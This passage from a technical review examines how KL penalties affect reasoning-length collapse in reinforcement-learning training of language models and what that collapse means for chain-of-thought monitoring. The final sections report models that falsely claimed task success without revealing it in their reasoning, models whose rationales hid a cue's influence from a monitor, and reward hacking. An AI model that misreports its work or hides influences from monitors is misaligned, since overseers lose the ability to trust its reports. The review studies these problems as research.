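The within-prompt correlation has the same sign as the early change in length in all three cases, while the pooled correlation has the opposite sign in two of them. The two MATH rows differ because a logarithm magnifies changes in tiny probabilities. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 6.9 to the log-probability but only 0.001 to the probability.

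These measurements cover one model before training, so they explain how the shortening starts but not where it ends. On MATH, the rationales recovered even though the correlation was negative. A correlation also doesn't prove that cutting a given rationale would help, since a long rationale may be a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. The team found more direct evidence in the untrained model, where the reference answer was more probable straight after the question than after a rationale the model had written.

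### Raising the KL coefficient

The team then added a KL penalty to the runs on long answers. A larger KL coefficient β kept the rationales longer, and the log-probability of the reference answer fell accordingly. The pattern was similar for both models on both datasets.

The paper presents these runs as training curves, and its text gives neither the coefficients nor the size of the losses. The earlier table gives a rough range. Llama reached a perplexity of 3.04 on proofs without a penalty, and an infinitely strong penalty would leave it at the base policy's 3.62. Anchored runs presumably fall between these values, unless the penalty made training unstable. The range for Qwen on Alpaca is much wider, from 2.44 to 4.04, so a strong anchor could prevent far more improvement there.

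The coefficient needed to stop a collapse also depends on whether the reward sums or averages log-probability over the answer's tokens. Suppose a very short rationale raises the log-probability of a 300-token proof by 0.01 per token, and the base policy writes such a rationale once in 1,000 responses. Under the log-probability reward, which is a sum, the short rationale scores 3 higher, and the formula for an even split gives a critical β of 3/6.9, or about 0.43. Under the average log-probability reward, it scores only 0.01 higher, and the critical β is about 0.0014. The same β is therefore 300 times as strong an anchor under the average reward.

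The team put the KL penalty in the loss, as DeepSeek's version of GRPO does, so the experiment tested the form that developers commonly use. Shah and colleagues showed that this form acts at each token like a KL divergence with the two distributions reversed, so the optimum derived for the standard penalty may not describe it well.

The paper also does not specify whether the KL penalty covered only the rationale or the reference answer as well. With likelihood-based rewards, the model generates only a rationale, and the training code then scores the reference answer. A penalty computed on sampled text would therefore apply only to the rationale. A penalty that also covered the reference answer would directly oppose the reward, which trains the model to make that answer more likely. Even a penalty on the rationale alone affects the answer indirectly, because the model uses the same parameters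 for both.

### Penalising short rationales

The second intervention left the base policy out of it and charged the model for every token below a threshold $l_0$:

$$R_l(z) = r \cdot \min\{\lvert z\rvert - l_0,\; 0\}$$

The thresholds were 100, 150, 300 and 500 tokens. A rationale at or above the threshold paid nothing. The team set $r$ separately for each method, model and dataset, using the first 40 steps of the run that had collapsed:

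$$r = \frac{\Delta R}{\Delta L}$$

Here $\Delta R$ is the rise in validation reward over those steps and $\Delta L$ is the fall in average length. If the reward had risen by 20 while rationales shrank by 400 tokens, $r$ would be 0.05, and with a threshold of 300 tokens, a 10-token rationale would lose 14.5 points. The penalty was meant to roughly cancel the benefit of shortening.

With the length penalty, higher thresholds kept the rationales longer, and the answers again became less probable. The penalty doesn't directly restrict the answer, so if KL anchoring did harm only by stopping the model from learning the proofs, the penalty should have done much less harm.

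Two problems complicate this comparison. Part of the early rise in reward surely came from learning to predict the answers, which would have happened at any rationale length. Counting all of it as a benefit of brevity makes $r$ too large, so the penalty was probably stronger than necessary. Some thresholds were also higher than the model's average rationale length before training. Qwen averaged 84 tokens on Alpaca, less than even the lowest threshold, and 500 tokens is above the average for both models on both datasets. These runs therefore tested whether forcing a model to write more would help, as well as whether keeping its original rationales would.

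This kind of penalty also doesn't distinguish filler from reasoning, so training a model to avoid short rationales doesn't particularly encourage useful ones. When Mule and colleagues tried a minimum length, the model repeated a few sentences.

### The warm start

A third experiment tried to remove the reason for shortening instead of opposing it. The team first fine-tuned the model on reference answers placed after rationales from the untrained Llama model, a step it calls a warm start. It then ran reinforcement learning with the log-probability, average log-probability and JEPO rewards.

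With KL anchoring, rationales still shortened from 474 tokens, but they tended to settle at 100 to 200 tokens instead of falling to about 5. Perplexity stayed close to that of supervised fine-tuning with the same compute. The team ran this experiment only with Llama on NuminaProof.

The 100 to 200 tokens that remained may not have contributed anything. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on reasoning before reinforcement learning can make the reasoning affect the answer more. Without that fine-tuning, a score for this effect fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during reinforcement learning. The score ended between 0.18 and 0.28 when the model was first fine-tuned on small amounts of expert reasoning. The warm start used the untrained model's own rationales and did not train on them, so it gave the model no examples of better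 reasoning to copy.

### Why the answers got worse

Three explanations for the loss are plausible. The KL penalty may have kept the model from learning the answers. The rationales themselves may have made the answers harder to predict. Or the extra terms may have slowed learning, so the anchored runs were simply further behind when training stopped.

The length penalty suggests that the first explanation is incomplete, and the untrained model's better predictions without a rationale support the second. But the warm start shows that a rationale need not keep making predictions worse. Once the model had practised answering after rationales, it kept 100 to 200 tokens of rationale, and its perplexity on proofs was about the same as that of a model with none. The rationale therefore used extra computing without improving predictions.

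The timing of the anchor therefore matters, because a KL penalty applied from the first step holds the model to long rationales while it is still bad at using them. Combining the warm start with a moderate KL coefficient would test whether most of the loss comes from that early period, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues do not describe such a run.

They also don't report a run with a larger KL coefficient on mathematics, where rationales clearly helped. Their results therefore show that anchoring hurts on long answers that the model could already predict equally well without reasoning. On a task where direct answers are much worse, an anchor might do less harm or even shorten the early dip.

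### Much longer training

Tang and colleagues got a better result on proofs with JEPO. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on proofs from the same source. At both sizes, JEPO predicted held-out proofs better than supervised fine-tuning after the same number of passes through the data, and it also finished ahead. The two teams' set-ups differed in many ways:

| | Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
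|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3B | 8B and 70B |
| Prompts per update | 8 | 128 for 8B, 64 for 70B |
| Rationales per prompt | 4 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0000004 |
| KL coefficient (β) | None in the main runs | 0.001 |
| JEPO against supervised fine-tuning | About equal | Better |
| Rationale length after JEPO | 34 tokens for Llama, 14 for Qwen | Not reported |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues say the critical difference was training for roughly ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. For the 8B model, the larger batches alone would cut the random error in each update by a factor of four, because each update used 512 rationales instead of 32.

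The small KL penalty may have contributed too. Tang and colleagues found early on that it helped keep the output format from breaking down and stopped noisy updates from moving the policy too far. The penalty's strength is hard to compare with that of the same β in other work, because their code divided each advantage by the standard deviation and capped it between −1 and +1. If the raw log-probabilities of a long proof varied by 10 between rationales, that division would make the penalty about ten times as strong relative to the reward.

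They also tested β values of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 on MATH, but did not report rationale lengths. With a stronger penalty, the model gained more training reward per unit of KL divergence from the base policy, but it also diverged less, so it improved less in a given number of steps. This fits the third explanation for the losses on long answers, since an anchored run may need more time. It does not rule out a lower ceiling, which the formula for the optimum also predicts. Training the anchored models until they stopped improving would distinguish the two explanations.

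It is also unclear whether JEPO's advantage on proofs came from reasoning. When Tang and colleagues cut the weight of the update's supervised term to 0.01 in the 70B model, progress slowed sharply, and when they removed the term, performance levelled off at a worse value. The supervised term was therefore essential, but plain supervised fine-tuning did worse than the full update. The rationales may have helped by contributing useful ideas about the proof. They may also have helped by varying the context, which would keep the model from memorising its training answers even if the reasoning was poor.

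The team says that rationales for long answers tended to be high-level outlines, which suggests that the rationales had not disappeared. Without their lengths, or a test that removes the rationales or swaps them between prompts, we can't know how much they mattered. Both teams evaluated their models on proofs by the probability the models gave a reference proof, so neither result shows whether the models got better at writing valid proofs themselves.

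## What has anchoring cost or gained in other training runs?

Outside the test on long answers, most of the evidence for KL penalties concerns stability, meaning whether reward, output format or accuracy suddenly breaks down during training. Very small penalties have improved stability. Few teams have compared response lengths with and without a penalty, and one that did found that the penalty slowed the shortening but didn't stop it.

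### The case for dropping the penalty

KL penalties became common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a second model that predicts human preferences. The penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, where it can exploit that model's errors. Even in RLHF, the penalty's value was in doubt. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model, which stood in for true preferences, to score policies trained with different penalties. The gold score depended on how far a policy had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. The penalty worked much like stopping the training early, though this result may be sensitive to other settings, according to the paper.

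Verifiable tasks weaken the original reason for the penalty, because a program that checks answers offers fewer errors to exploit. By mid-2025, DAPO and three other projects had argued for dropping the penalty. According to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA technical report, they argued that a model naturally moves away from its base policy as it learns to reason at length. If so, penalizing that movement would hold back the learning.

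Lambert adds that reinforcement learning stays fairly close to the base policy even without a penalty, because the model learns from its own samples. Among the policies that solve a new task, training tends to find one with a small KL divergence from the base policy. Staying close does not guarantee that the model keeps reasoning, however, because a complete switch to direct answers can add little KL divergence.

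### Prolonged training with a moving reference

The NVIDIA team kept the penalty, arguing that the case for dropping it applies mainly to base models that have had no fine-tuning. Its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, could already write coherent rationales, so staying close to it had some value. The team trained this model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with a KL coefficient β of 0.0001.

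In a comparison of short runs, entropy fell sharply early in training under plain GRPO without a KL penalty. The small penalty slowed the decline, as did DAPO's looser limit on raising the probability of unlikely tokens. The team used both in its final recipe. This evidence for the penalty concerns entropy, not accuracy or rationale length.

Over a long run, the KL penalty began to hinder training. As the policy moved away from the reference, the KL term took up more of the loss and the updates shrank. The team therefore replaced the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the trained policy, and also reset the optimiser, clearing its running averages of past gradients. When the team extended the first run without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply. After a reset, training recovered and continued to improve. Each reset changed both the reference and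 the optimiser, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the recovery.

The final model improved on the starting model by about 15% in mathematics, 14% in coding and 55% on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong markers. The gains can't be attributed to the KL penalty alone, because the team did not report an equally long run without it.

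Response length fell at first, while the model adapted to a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and then grew as validation scores improved. In the third of eight runs, it jumped because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. A penalty for unfinished responses reduced it a little. None of these changes isolates the effect of the KL penalty.

Resets have a drawback for anyone who wants to preserve reasoning. Suppose training reaches the optimum before each reset and the rewards stay the same. Each round then multiplies the policy by another factor of $e^{R/\beta}$, and after $n$ rounds

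$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{nR(y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for a fixed reference with a coefficient of $\beta/n$. In the earlier example, the base policy answers directly once in 1,000 responses and direct answers earn 0.05 more. At β = 0.05, direct answers make up 0.27% of responses after one round, 52% after seven and 96% after ten. Resets therefore allow a collapse to happen in stages if the reward favours it. If the rationales have already shrunk when a reset comes, the penalty will then discourage moving away from the short ones.

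*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared reference resets with the equivalent schedule, which keeps the original reference and lowers the coefficient to $\beta/i$ in round $i$. The schedule did better than a fixed coefficient, and resets did better than both. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near the region where the reward model worked well in the previous round. A program that checks answers has no such region, so the advantage may not carry over to verifiable tasks.

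### Visual-spatial questions

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* that training could break down without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about videos of indoor scenes, such as how large a room is or which object is closest to a stool. Before training, these models did best when the prompt asked only for a short answer. In one example, the model went through the objects one by one but missed the sofa, the correct answer, and chose the table.

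The team built more than 100,000 training questions from 3D scans of rooms and trained the 2-billion-parameter model with GRPO under three prompts. The model had to reason step by step under the "think" prompt, analyze what the video showed under the "observe" prompt, and give only a short answer under the third. All three versions received a reward for accuracy. The first two also received a format reward of 1 if the response used the required markers and 0 otherwise.

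The format reward collapsed during training without a KL penalty, but not with a penalty of β = 0.0001. Liao and colleagues conclude that GRPO needs at least a small penalty here, possibly because of the nature of spatial questions. Their evidence is one pair of reward curves and concerns only stability, since they did not measure rationale length.

Some responses in the "observe" runs had the right markers with nothing between them and still earned the full format reward. The team's default coefficient was 0.0001, so the penalty that protected the format probably did not prevent empty rationales. A reward for length did not fix this either, because some responses then added extra markers instead of reasoning.

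A small penalty can plausibly prevent a broken format without preventing an empty rationale. A broken format loses reward, so the reward and the penalty both push the policy back. Only the penalty discourages an empty rationale, and if direct answers are more accurate, the reward works against the penalty. In the earlier one-in-1,000 example, an advantage of only 0.0007 outweighs a penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001. Stable training is therefore weak evidence that a penalty preserves reasoning.

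The version trained without rationales also scored best on average:

| Training | Prompt in the test | Average | Object count | Room size | Relative direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Short answer | 23.3 | 21.4 | 31.1 | 27.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Short answer | 29.6 | 29.6 | 33.5 | 28.3 |
| GRPO, "think" | "Think" | 29.6 | 35.0 | 25.2 | 38.5 |
| GRPO, "observe" | "Observe" | 31.2 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 41.8 |
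| GRPO, short answer | Short answer | 35.4 | 53.6 | 43.4 | 30.9 |

Results differed widely by question type, which the average doesn't show. Direct answers were far better for counting objects, while rationales were 8 to 11 points better for relative direction. A penalty strong enough to preserve reasoning on every question would help with relative direction and probably hurt counting.

The two models trained with rationales also did worse when the test prompt asked for a short answer, scoring 26.1 and 28.0. They may have scored lower because they lost the benefit of the rationales or because the prompt was unfamiliar. When Liao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only to give short answers, its average rose from 32.2 to 40.7.

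### A direct comparison of length

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared response lengths with and without a KL penalty in models rewarded for confidence in their own output instead of for correct code. Under one such reward, Self-Certainty, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's responses shrank. A penalty with β = 0.005 slowed the shrinking, and responses at the end of training were longer and more varied than without it. The penalty also moderately reduced collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

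This coefficient is 50 times the one that Liao and colleagues and the NVIDIA team used, but it only slowed the change. The comparison may not predict what happens under a correctness reward, because a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Longer responses are also not evidence of better code.

### Anchoring only the prompts at risk

Using the same KL coefficient for every prompt restrains useful changes as well as harmful ones. Zhou (2026) tried to avoid this in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* by anchoring only some prompts, to preserve rare correct solutions that training can eliminate even as the model's first attempts improve.

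If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p = 0.01$ per attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. But a GRPO group of eight responses has a 92% chance of containing no correct one, so training seldom reinforces a correct solution. Meanwhile, updates from other prompts can make correct solutions to this problem even less likely.

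Zhou's method samples eight responses per training prompt from the frozen base policy. It uses ordinary GRPO without a KL penalty on prompts with at least one correct response. On the rest, about 70% of prompts, it applies only a KL penalty, with β = 1.

Over three runs on olympiad-level mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B trained with anchoring averaged 29.0% accuracy on a single attempt, compared with 25.1% for ordinary GRPO. With 256 attempts, the anchored model solved 73.0% of problems, compared with 68.3% for GRPO and 69.1% for the untrained base model. In a separate study of 3,000 prompts, the GRPO model could no longer solve an average of 654 problems that the base model had solved only rarely, compared with 91 for the anchored version.

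Zhou also ran several alternatives once each:

| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a penalty | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| KL penalty on every prompt, β = 0.035 | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| GRPO stopped at step 300 of 1,000 | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| GRPO without the prompts at risk | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| KL penalty only on the prompts at risk | 28.8% | 73.2% |

The uniform penalty lowered the single-attempt score by 1.2 points and raised the score with 256 attempts by 1.9. Early stopping produced nearly the same gain without lowering the single-attempt score, which fits the older result from RLHF. Leaving out the at-risk prompts also improved both scores, so part of the method's benefit comes from not applying the reward to them. Anchoring those prompts added a further 2.1 points on single attempts and 2.7 with 256.

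Zhou's formula adds the $k_1$ estimator of the penalty to the loss, which makes these comparisons harder to interpret. If the training code differentiates the estimator directly, the penalty barely anchors the policy, as Shah and colleagues showed. The run with a uniform penalty would then be a poor test of KL anchoring. The selective anchor did better than leaving the prompts out, which suggests that it had some effect, but that comparison has only one run of each.

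Zhou measured accuracy and the variety of answers, but not rationale length. The method may anchor the wrong prompts for preventing length collapse, because reasoning is most likely to disappear on problems that the model can answer directly, and those prompts usually get no penalty. But skipping the rationale is a general habit, so anchoring 70% of prompts might also discourage it on the rest.

### Shortcuts that the reference already contains

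In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO. Reward and response length kept rising, but accuracy on new problems (AIME 2024) peaked and then fell. They resumed training from the best checkpoint, using it as the reference policy and testing several KL coefficients.

With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still fell, but later. With β = 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving. When the team used the original base model as the reference, accuracy fell rapidly. Results were similar with $k_3$ and with $k_2$, which gives the correct gradient when used in the loss, so a biased gradient does not explain the failure.

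Huang and colleagues attribute it to the order of the two distributions. With the trained policy first, an order known as reverse KL, the penalty charges little for abandoning what the reference often writes. Suppose the reference uses a shortcut in 10% of responses and a sounder method in the other 90%, and training makes the sounder method rare:

| Sounder method after training | Trained policy first | Reference first |
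|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 responses | 2.29 nats | 5.9 nats |
| 1 in 1,000,000 responses | 2.30 nats | 12.1 nats |

The usual KL penalty hardly changes as the policy nearly stops using the sounder method. A policy can therefore settle on a shortcut with little penalty if the reference policy already uses it fairly often. If the shortcut is to answer directly, anchoring gives little protection to a model that already skips its reasoning in one out of ten responses.

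The team's measurements fit this account. Raising β reduced KL(policy‖reference) sharply but KL(reference‖policy) much less. This is evidence that the policy had stopped producing some of the reference's outputs, though the divergences alone do not identify the shortcuts.

ARMOR replaces the penalty with examples. Each training group includes one correct response sampled from the reference policy, so an established solution can earn reward even after the trained policy has stopped producing it. The method also applies the update to a mixture of the two policies,

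$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = \alpha\,\pi_\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$$

which permits larger changes to the probability of tokens that the reference favours. Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose from 40.6% at the best DAPO checkpoint to 45.8% after 200 more steps. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it rose from 45.6% to 54.3%. The added responses stabilised training, while the mixture raised the peak accuracy. Resetting the reference periodically raised it further.

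Response length had been growing in the DAPO run, so these experiments address accuracy and stability but don't test a remedy for length collapse. The added responses could in principle help with length collapse too, because if the reference reasons before it answers, every group contains at least one correct response with a rationale for the update to reinforce.

### Settings in recent models

Developers of open models have mostly weakened or removed the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026) removed it "to accelerate RL improvement" but gives no figures for the effect. Its mathematics and science training data included only problems that an earlier model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved. Direct answers to such problems would seldom have been right, so the risk of length collapse was probably low. According to Lambert, the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty or reference policy.

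Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, also set β to 0 when they trained Qwen models to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Training often broke down after about 300 steps. Lambert, who worked on the project, reports that a small KL penalty made these collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The reasoning did not disappear, and responses grew longer over the first 150 steps as performance improved. The 9-billion-parameter model's score on one benchmark of terminal tasks rose from 20.5% to 29.6%.

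The team found other ways to stabilise training. It used higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, sampled 32 responses per prompt instead of 8, and made the simulated computers more reliable. With better infrastructure, a run that would have broken down at 300 steps could train smoothly to 1,000.

Lambert explains that in tasks with many turns, the most urgent problem is a mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token. Ivison and colleagues exclude tokens for which the gap is too large, and *GLM-5* excludes a token if one probability is more than twice the other. These limits compare the policy with a very recent copy of itself, so they do not stop it from losing its reasoning over hundreds of small updates and cannot replace an anchor to the base policy.

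*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in mathematics, though the report does not list the coefficients. It also corrects the usual estimator. With $w_t$ again the base policy's probability for a token divided by the trained policy's, the gradient of $k_3$ in the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta k_3 = (1-w_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$$

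If the base policy finds a token 1,000 times as likely as the trained policy does, the update pushes its probability up with a weight of 999. A few such tokens can disrupt training even when β is small. DeepSeek multiplies $k_3$ by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. When those two policies are the same, the gradient becomes

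$$(k_3 + 1 - w_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t) = -\log w_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$$

and the weight drops to 6.9. Since Shah and colleagues got better accuracy with a correct gradient than with $k_3$ in the loss, some of the cost that teams attribute to KL anchoring may come from the estimator.

KL coefficients are also hard to compare between recipes. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested β = 1, which it describes as far above usual values such as 0.04. When the team combined this penalty with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, training needed about as many successful groups of responses as it did without either the penalty or the division. This is consistent with the division offsetting the penalty by increasing the weight of the reward.

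An older approach avoids choosing a fixed coefficient. As Lambert recounts, the first work on RLHF for language models set a target for the divergence and adjusted β after each step:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the relative gap between the current divergence and the target, clipped to [−0.2, 0.2], so β changes by at most 2% per step. A target is easier to relate to length collapse than a coefficient. If the base policy answers directly once in 1,000 responses, a policy that stays within 3 nats of it can answer directly at most about 53% of the time, regardless of reward scale.

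## What do collapse and anchoring do to the value of reading the reasoning?

When the reasoning collapses in length, an overseer has little to read. KL anchoring can preserve the text by pulling it towards what the base policy would have written, but that text may no longer match what the trained model does.

### What a monitor learns from a rationale

Developers often use one model, called a monitor, to check another model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour, such as whether it relied on a hint. Faithfulness is a broader requirement, since reasoning can misdescribe much of how the model reached its answer and still reveal the one influence the monitor is meant to detect.

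Across 24 test environments, OpenAI found that monitors almost always did much better when they could read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* (2026) and also concluded that the reasoning is currently the most informative signal. Actions alone provide a baseline, mainly for tasks where a harmful action is obvious. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the reasoning may be a fragile source of information. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, pre-deployment tests now indicate that several of the properties that make the reasoning informative are weakening.

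*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), OpenAI's full paper on these tests, also tracked monitorability through the reinforcement learning of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, where it largely rose and fell with the number of reasoning tokens. Monitorability rose early in both runs and dropped considerably in the middle of the GPT-5.1 Codex Max run. On two sets of questions with planted hints, o3 became harder to monitor, probably because it reasoned less on them. This evidence is correlational and comes from only two runs.

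How much a monitor loses when a rationale disappears depends partly on whether the model needed the rationale. In one group of OpenAI's tests, the model could not complete the task because its tools failed, and the monitor had to detect whether the model falsely reported success. For some of these false reports, the rationale contained no sign of the deception. *Monitoring Monitorability* suggests that the model could misreport its results without reasoning about it first. Length collapse occurs mostly on tasks that a model can do without reasoning, so some of the lost rationales may have revealed little.

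Keeping the reasoning can also require more compute or reduce accuracy. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could nearly match a larger model reasoning briefly, while being much easier to monitor. It calls the extra compute a "monitorability tax". Some anchored models similarly lose accuracy, which is worthwhile only if the preserved text is informative.

### Scoring a monitor

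Many of these tests plant a cue in the prompt, such as a colleague's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, and check whether a monitor can detect its influence. Let $X=1$ if the cue is present, $Y=1$ if the model gives the answer it suggests, and $Z=1$ if the monitor flags the cue as an influence. Some models would have given that answer anyway, so the score first estimates the share of cued answers that the cue caused:

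$$R_{\text{effect}} = \frac{\Pr(Y=1 \mid X=1) - \Pr(Y=1 \mid X=0)}{\Pr(Y=1 \mid X=1)}$$

The monitor's detection rate is the share of cued answers it flags, divided by $R_{\text{effect}}$ and capped at 1. The final score, called g-mean², multiplies this by the monitor's accuracy on negative cases:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\Pr(Z=1 \mid X=1, Y=1)}{R_{\text{effect}}}\right)\sqrt{\text{TNR}_0\,\text{TNR}_1}$$

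$\text{TNR}_0$ is the share of responses that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged when the prompt does not contain the cue. $\text{TNR}_1$ is the same share when the prompt contains the cue but the model does not follow it.

Suppose a model chooses a wrong option 20% of the time without a cue and 60% of the time with one. The cue then accounts for two thirds of the wrong answers given with the cue. If the monitor flags half of all the wrong answers given with the cue, its detection rate is 0.75 (one half divided by two thirds). With true negative rates of 0.95 and 0.90, the score is 0.69.

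If the rationale is empty, a monitor that reads only the rationale has nothing to flag, so its detection rate and score are both zero. Complete length collapse is therefore the worst case on this measure, but partial shortening can have quite different effects.

### Does shortening hide more?

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, shortened the rationales of three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems with GRPO and no KL penalty, using three kinds of length pressure:

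- ThinkPrune cuts off responses at a fixed limit, so it puts no pressure on those that are already short.
- L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalises any deviation from it. The team tested targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- A group length penalty rewards correct responses for being shorter than others to the same problem.

The first test measured whether a monitor could tell that a model had tailored its advice to a user's views. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with rationales up to 70% shorter. The shortest rationales still opened with a summary of the user's profile and related the answer to it. Admitting an influence may take only one sentence, which fits even in a short rationale.

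The result was different on medical questions, where the cue was a sentence that named a wrong diagnosis and claimed that colleagues favoured it or that doctors often made it. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models, but by more than 0.2 for all three models trained with the 512-token target. The score for Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

Shortening hid the cue in two ways. First, some rationales omitted it. With the 512-token target, the monitor classified Qwen3-8B as ignoring the cue in 40% of the responses that followed it, up from 6% before training. Second, some rationales mentioned the cue only as agreeing with a clinical argument. The share that did so rose from 11% to 37% for Qwen3-4B. A search for mentions of the cue would have missed this second problem.

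The drop in monitorability depended more on how much training had shortened the rationales relative to the original model's (a correlation of 0.68). The number of tokens left did not explain it. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer rationales than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 against 0.83. The 512-token target also did general damage, cutting accuracy on MATH-500 by 20 to 24 points. But the 1,000-token target reduced accuracy nearly as much, by 14 to 22 points, and usually reduced monitorability much less, so general damage probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

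In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that a tighter length limit during training improved monitorability. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with response limits of 4,096, 6,144 and 8,192 tokens. On questions with misleading hints, the average monitorability scores were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.29, respectively. They suggest that a generous limit encourages diffuse, repetitive reasoning that is harder to monitor.

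Higher monitorability scores don't necessarily mean that the rationale has more influence on the answer. In most of the team's tests, models were easier to monitor when their responses were less varied and when they paid more attention to the prompt. Attention from the answer to the rationale was often lower in the more monitorable models. A model could therefore repeat the hint in its rationale and use the hint to choose its answer, without the rationale affecting the choice.

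The team checked this by changing the conclusion at the end of a rationale and seeing whether the answer changed too. For Qwen3-4B, this measure mostly rose and fell with the monitorability score. The relationship was less consistent for the DeepSeek model, which was also the model used in the length experiment.

### Can both results be right?

The studies varied different things:

| Source | What changed | Effect on monitorability |
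|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More reasoning at the time of use | Usually higher |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues, user's views | Training that shortened rationales by up to 70% | Fell by 0.08 at most |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues, medical cues | Training with a 512-token target | Fell by more than 0.2 in all three models |
| Xiong and colleagues | Response limit in training lowered from 8,192 to 4,096 tokens | Rose from 0.29 to 0.36 |

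These results are compatible. A 4,096-token limit can remove repetition and still leave plenty of room to mention a hint, while a 512-token target forces the model to leave out much more. Using more tokens on a question also differs from training a model to write shorter rationales, because training can change what the model includes at any length.

Earlier studies disagreed too. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from a word-count penalty, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that penalising rationales above a fixed length reduced monitorability in toy tasks.

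Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of faithfulness. Suppose a rationale includes a professor's preference for option B and a promise to work independently, but still ends with B. A keyword search would count the hint as disclosed, but a judge looking for stated reliance on it would not. When small reasoning models were trained with a length penalty on correct mathematics answers, they looked less faithful by keyword search but more faithful by the judge's standard, increasingly so as their rationales got shorter. The placement of the hint in the prompt also changed the results. These rationales were still far from empty, and the trend cannot continue all the way to collapse because an empty rationale contains no disclosure.

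Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a third definition, which asks whether a rationale helps someone predict the model's other answers. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and, in one condition, its rationale. It then guesses the model's answer to a similar question. If its accuracy is $a_{\text{no}}$ without the rationale and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, faithfulness is the share of the possible improvement that the rationale provides:

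$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1-a_{\text{no}}}$$

For the original Olmo3-7B, rationales raised accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which gives a score of 38%. After training with the 512-token target, the score was 22%. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training method.

Most of that loss came from less consistent answers rather than less informative rationales. When predicting diabetes, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others. After training with the 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for the first group, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its rationales still treated glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed them reliably.

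Shortening the reasoning did not always make it less faithful. The group length penalty cut the length of Qwen3-8B's rationales by 65% and raised its faithfulness score from 29.8% to 33.1%. Across all 15 combinations, changes in faithfulness correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

None of these models' reasoning shrank to almost nothing, as it does in a full collapse. Even with the 512-token target, the models averaged 235 to 783 tokens on general-knowledge questions, compared with 5 to 17 in most of Kwiatkowski and colleagues' collapsed runs on long answers. The findings on moderate shortening therefore offer little reassurance about collapse.

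### Anchored rationales that omit the behaviour

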